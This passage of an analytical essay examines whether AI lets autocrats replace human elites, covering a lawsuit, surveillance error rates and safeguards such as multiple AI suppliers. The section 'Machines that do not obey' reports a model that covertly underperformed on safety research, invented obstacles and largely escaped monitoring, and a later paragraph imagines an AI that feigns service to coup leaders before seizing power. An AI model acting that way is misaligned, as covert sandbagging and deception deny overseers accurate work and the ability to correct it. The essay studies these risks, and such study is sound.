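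On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

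Thayer (2026) makes a serious case for the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that an army cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The president, unlike Anthropic, was also elected, but a dictator would make the same case.

Anthropic refused and stayed in business, though it says the designation cost it billions of dollars. It could also sue and criticise the government in public. Hugo Junkers had no such protection in 1933, when he signed over his patents under threat of a treason charge. An AI supplier in Russia or China would probably be in a situation closer to his.

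### False alarms and missed plotters

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better technology cannot free an autocrat from having to choose between false alarms and missed opponents. They call this the *calibration dilemma*.

Take the earlier case of ten plotters among 10,000 officials. At different settings, the monitoring system might perform as follows.

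| Setting | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent officials flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 10 | 0 | 500 | 2% |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Very strict | 2 | 8 | 1 | 67% |

If the ruler arrests everyone flagged at the very loose setting, he loses a twentieth of his officials and frightens the rest. The strict setting leaves five plotters free, which could be enough for a coup if one of them commands the palace guard. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash.

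The dilemma is probably less severe for elites than for the public. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system that scans a million people for ten real threats with 99 per cent accuracy. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, far too many to investigate properly. But a ruler could investigate the 109 officials flagged at the loose setting. If a second check also caught nine plotters in ten and wrongly accused 1 per cent of the innocent, about eight plotters and one innocent official would remain on the list.

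Using two checks works only if they make different mistakes. If both rely on the same messages, both could flag an innocent official with suspicious friends and miss a plotter who never used a telephone. The ruler could have human investigators do the second check, but they would then gain the kind of leverage security chiefs have now.

Even an inaccurate system can deter plotters who believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff weakens once people see the system fail. If a plot nearly succeeded, every other official would learn that the ruler could not see everything.

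Frightened officials may also give the system false data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide trouble when their superiors want stability, and to exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. Officials can misuse the system too, as in 2022, when officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

Officials have even more reason to distort data about themselves. If they know a system scores their messages and contacts, loyal and disloyal officials alike will praise the ruler and avoid anyone in trouble. Records of past plots can be misleading too. A system trained on Stalin's police files would have treated forced confessions as true and looked for people who resembled the victims.

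A ruler could avoid some of these problems by collecting data directly, since bank records and telephone locations are harder to fake than a written report. Yet even in China, PRIO points out, the party's control rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. PRIO thinks AI may make more difference in countries that never built such a network, because their governments can now buy ready-made surveillance systems. They may have fewer local officials to worry about, but they will depend more on the seller.

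### Machines that do not obey

The argument for replacing elites with AI assumes that AI will do what its owner wants. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported a counterexample on 4 November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

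On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented it as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The lower completion rate was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards desired behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

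Officials resist orders in a similar way, by losing files or asking for clarification. A ruler who told such a system to prepare cases against his ministers might get weak cases and not know why.

But this is only indirect evidence about how a ruler's AI would behave. GPT-6 Astra was doing research, not protecting a ruler, and it did its work badly but did not change sides. A ruler would also try to train ethical doubts out of his systems, whereas OpenAI says that open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Still, OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, which should worry a ruler because he could not be sure that his own training had worked.

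The worked example showed that the ruler would not need perfect obedience. Governments also have reason to buy the most obedient systems available. The appeals court in Washington treated the possibility that a model would stop working as a reason to exclude its supplier.

Machines that run the same software would also tend to fail together. When the Romanian army stopped shooting in 1989, many soldiers and officers had to decide whether to refuse orders. A thousand robots running one model might all refuse or all obey, depending on how one developer had trained it.

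A disobedient AI might not help elites or the public either. Forethought considers coup leaders who rely on AI that only pretends to serve them. The coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself.

### Acting before the machines are ready

Elites who expect to lose their leverage have reason to act while they still have it. In the worked example, the official's position is worth 10 and revolting at once is worth 7. If he waits until machines guard the ruler, he keeps his 10 only if the ruler never takes everything. He should therefore revolt now if he thinks the ruler is more than 30 per cent likely to do so.

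This gives the ruler a reason to hide the programme. Suppose the official learns of it only after the first machines have reduced a revolt's chance of success to 0.75. Revolting is then worth 2.5, so he should revolt only if he thinks a total seizure is more than 75 per cent likely. The ruler can also speed up the programme, which leaves elites less time to find one another while they could still win.

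Threatened elites have sometimes acted early, as Prigozhin did in 2023 and the plotters against Gorbachev did in 1991. Both attempts failed, but Zimbabwe's generals, who also feared dismissal, succeeded in 2017.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that most powerful people would lose if AI concentrated power in very few hands, which gives them a reason to unite against it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gave several reasons they might not. AI could develop faster than institutions can respond. People may not know what the systems can do or who controls them, and may mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment could distract them. AI could also make many existing elites so much richer that they see little reason to resist.

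In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, Hadshar adds that AI may already have replaced some of the officials who would have objected. If AI systems have no good way to report wrongdoing, there would also be fewer whistleblowers.

Hadshar mostly describes democracies, where millions of people would have to notice the danger. A ruling coalition is much smaller, and its members watch the ruler closely because their careers depend on him. Confusion and distraction should therefore affect them less. But they cannot discuss their fears openly, and rulers have long experience of buying them off one at a time.

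The order in which AI replaces people could also divide them. Office work is easier to automate than physical work, so tax officials and intelligence analysts would probably lose their leverage before generals did. The generals might welcome this, as German officers welcomed the destruction of the SA, and later find that they had fewer allies left. But they would still have their troops, and they would have had more warning than the officials. A ruler therefore runs less risk if he starts with clerks and keeps paying everyone else than if he starts with the army or announces a date for the replacements.

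### Proposals to preserve the power to refuse

Several proposals would keep people or institutions able to refuse a leader who relies on AI. Forethought designed its recommendations for democracies but thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

| Proposal | Who could enforce it in a democracy | Who could enforce it under an established autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| AI bound by law | Courts, legislators, developers and outside auditors | Nobody at home, though a foreign developer might build in limits |
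| Several independent suppliers | Legislators, through purchasing rules | Only the ruler, who might want suppliers to check one another |
| Divided command of automated forces | Legislators, courts and the officers who share command | Elites who still have troops of their own |
| Human control of military decisions | Legislators, courts and officers | Officers, as long as the ruler needs them |

An AI system bound by law would refuse to help a president cancel an election illegally. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI, because AI is not a legal person and punishment cannot deter it. He thinks authoritarian states face this problem as much as democracies do. His objection is weaker against rules that developers train into a system, since these do not depend on punishment. The greater difficulty under autocracy is that the ruler controls the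 law. After the Enabling Act of 1933, Hitler's cabinet could pass laws that departed from the constitution, and a law-abiding machine would have enforced them.

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system could not control everything. But having other suppliers made it easier for Hegseth to dismiss Anthropic's objections. Suppose there are four suppliers, and each would independently refuse an illegal order half the time. If the ruler needs only one of them to comply, all four must refuse to stop him, and the chance of that is 6 per cent. If he needs all four, one refusal is enough, and the chance of stopping him rises to 94 per cent. Buying from several suppliers therefore preserves their power to refuse only if each runs something essential that the others cannot quickly take over.

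Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An autocrat might divide his automated forces so that no one commander could overthrow him, but he would want to keep the power to direct all of them himself. To meet the proposal, he would have to give up that power, for example by requiring codes from two independent commanders before armed machines could enter the capital. Saudi princes with their own troops might once have won such terms from a king, but a ruler who has nothing to fear from his commanders has no reason to agree to them.

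Under human control of military decisions, a person would have to approve each attack and could refuse. How well this restrains a ruler depends on how many people he needs and who chooses them. He could handpick fifty operators more easily than he could learn the loyalties of 10,000 soldiers, which is impossible. Even democracies have gaps in their rules on military AI. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, so limits in Europe have to come from other laws or from the armed forces themselves.

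Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It expects terms of service to last longer if the technology enforces them, because the leader could not remove them without help. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual, yet the Defense Department would not accept them. A government that fears a model might shut down in battle is unlikely to buy one with limits it cannot lift.
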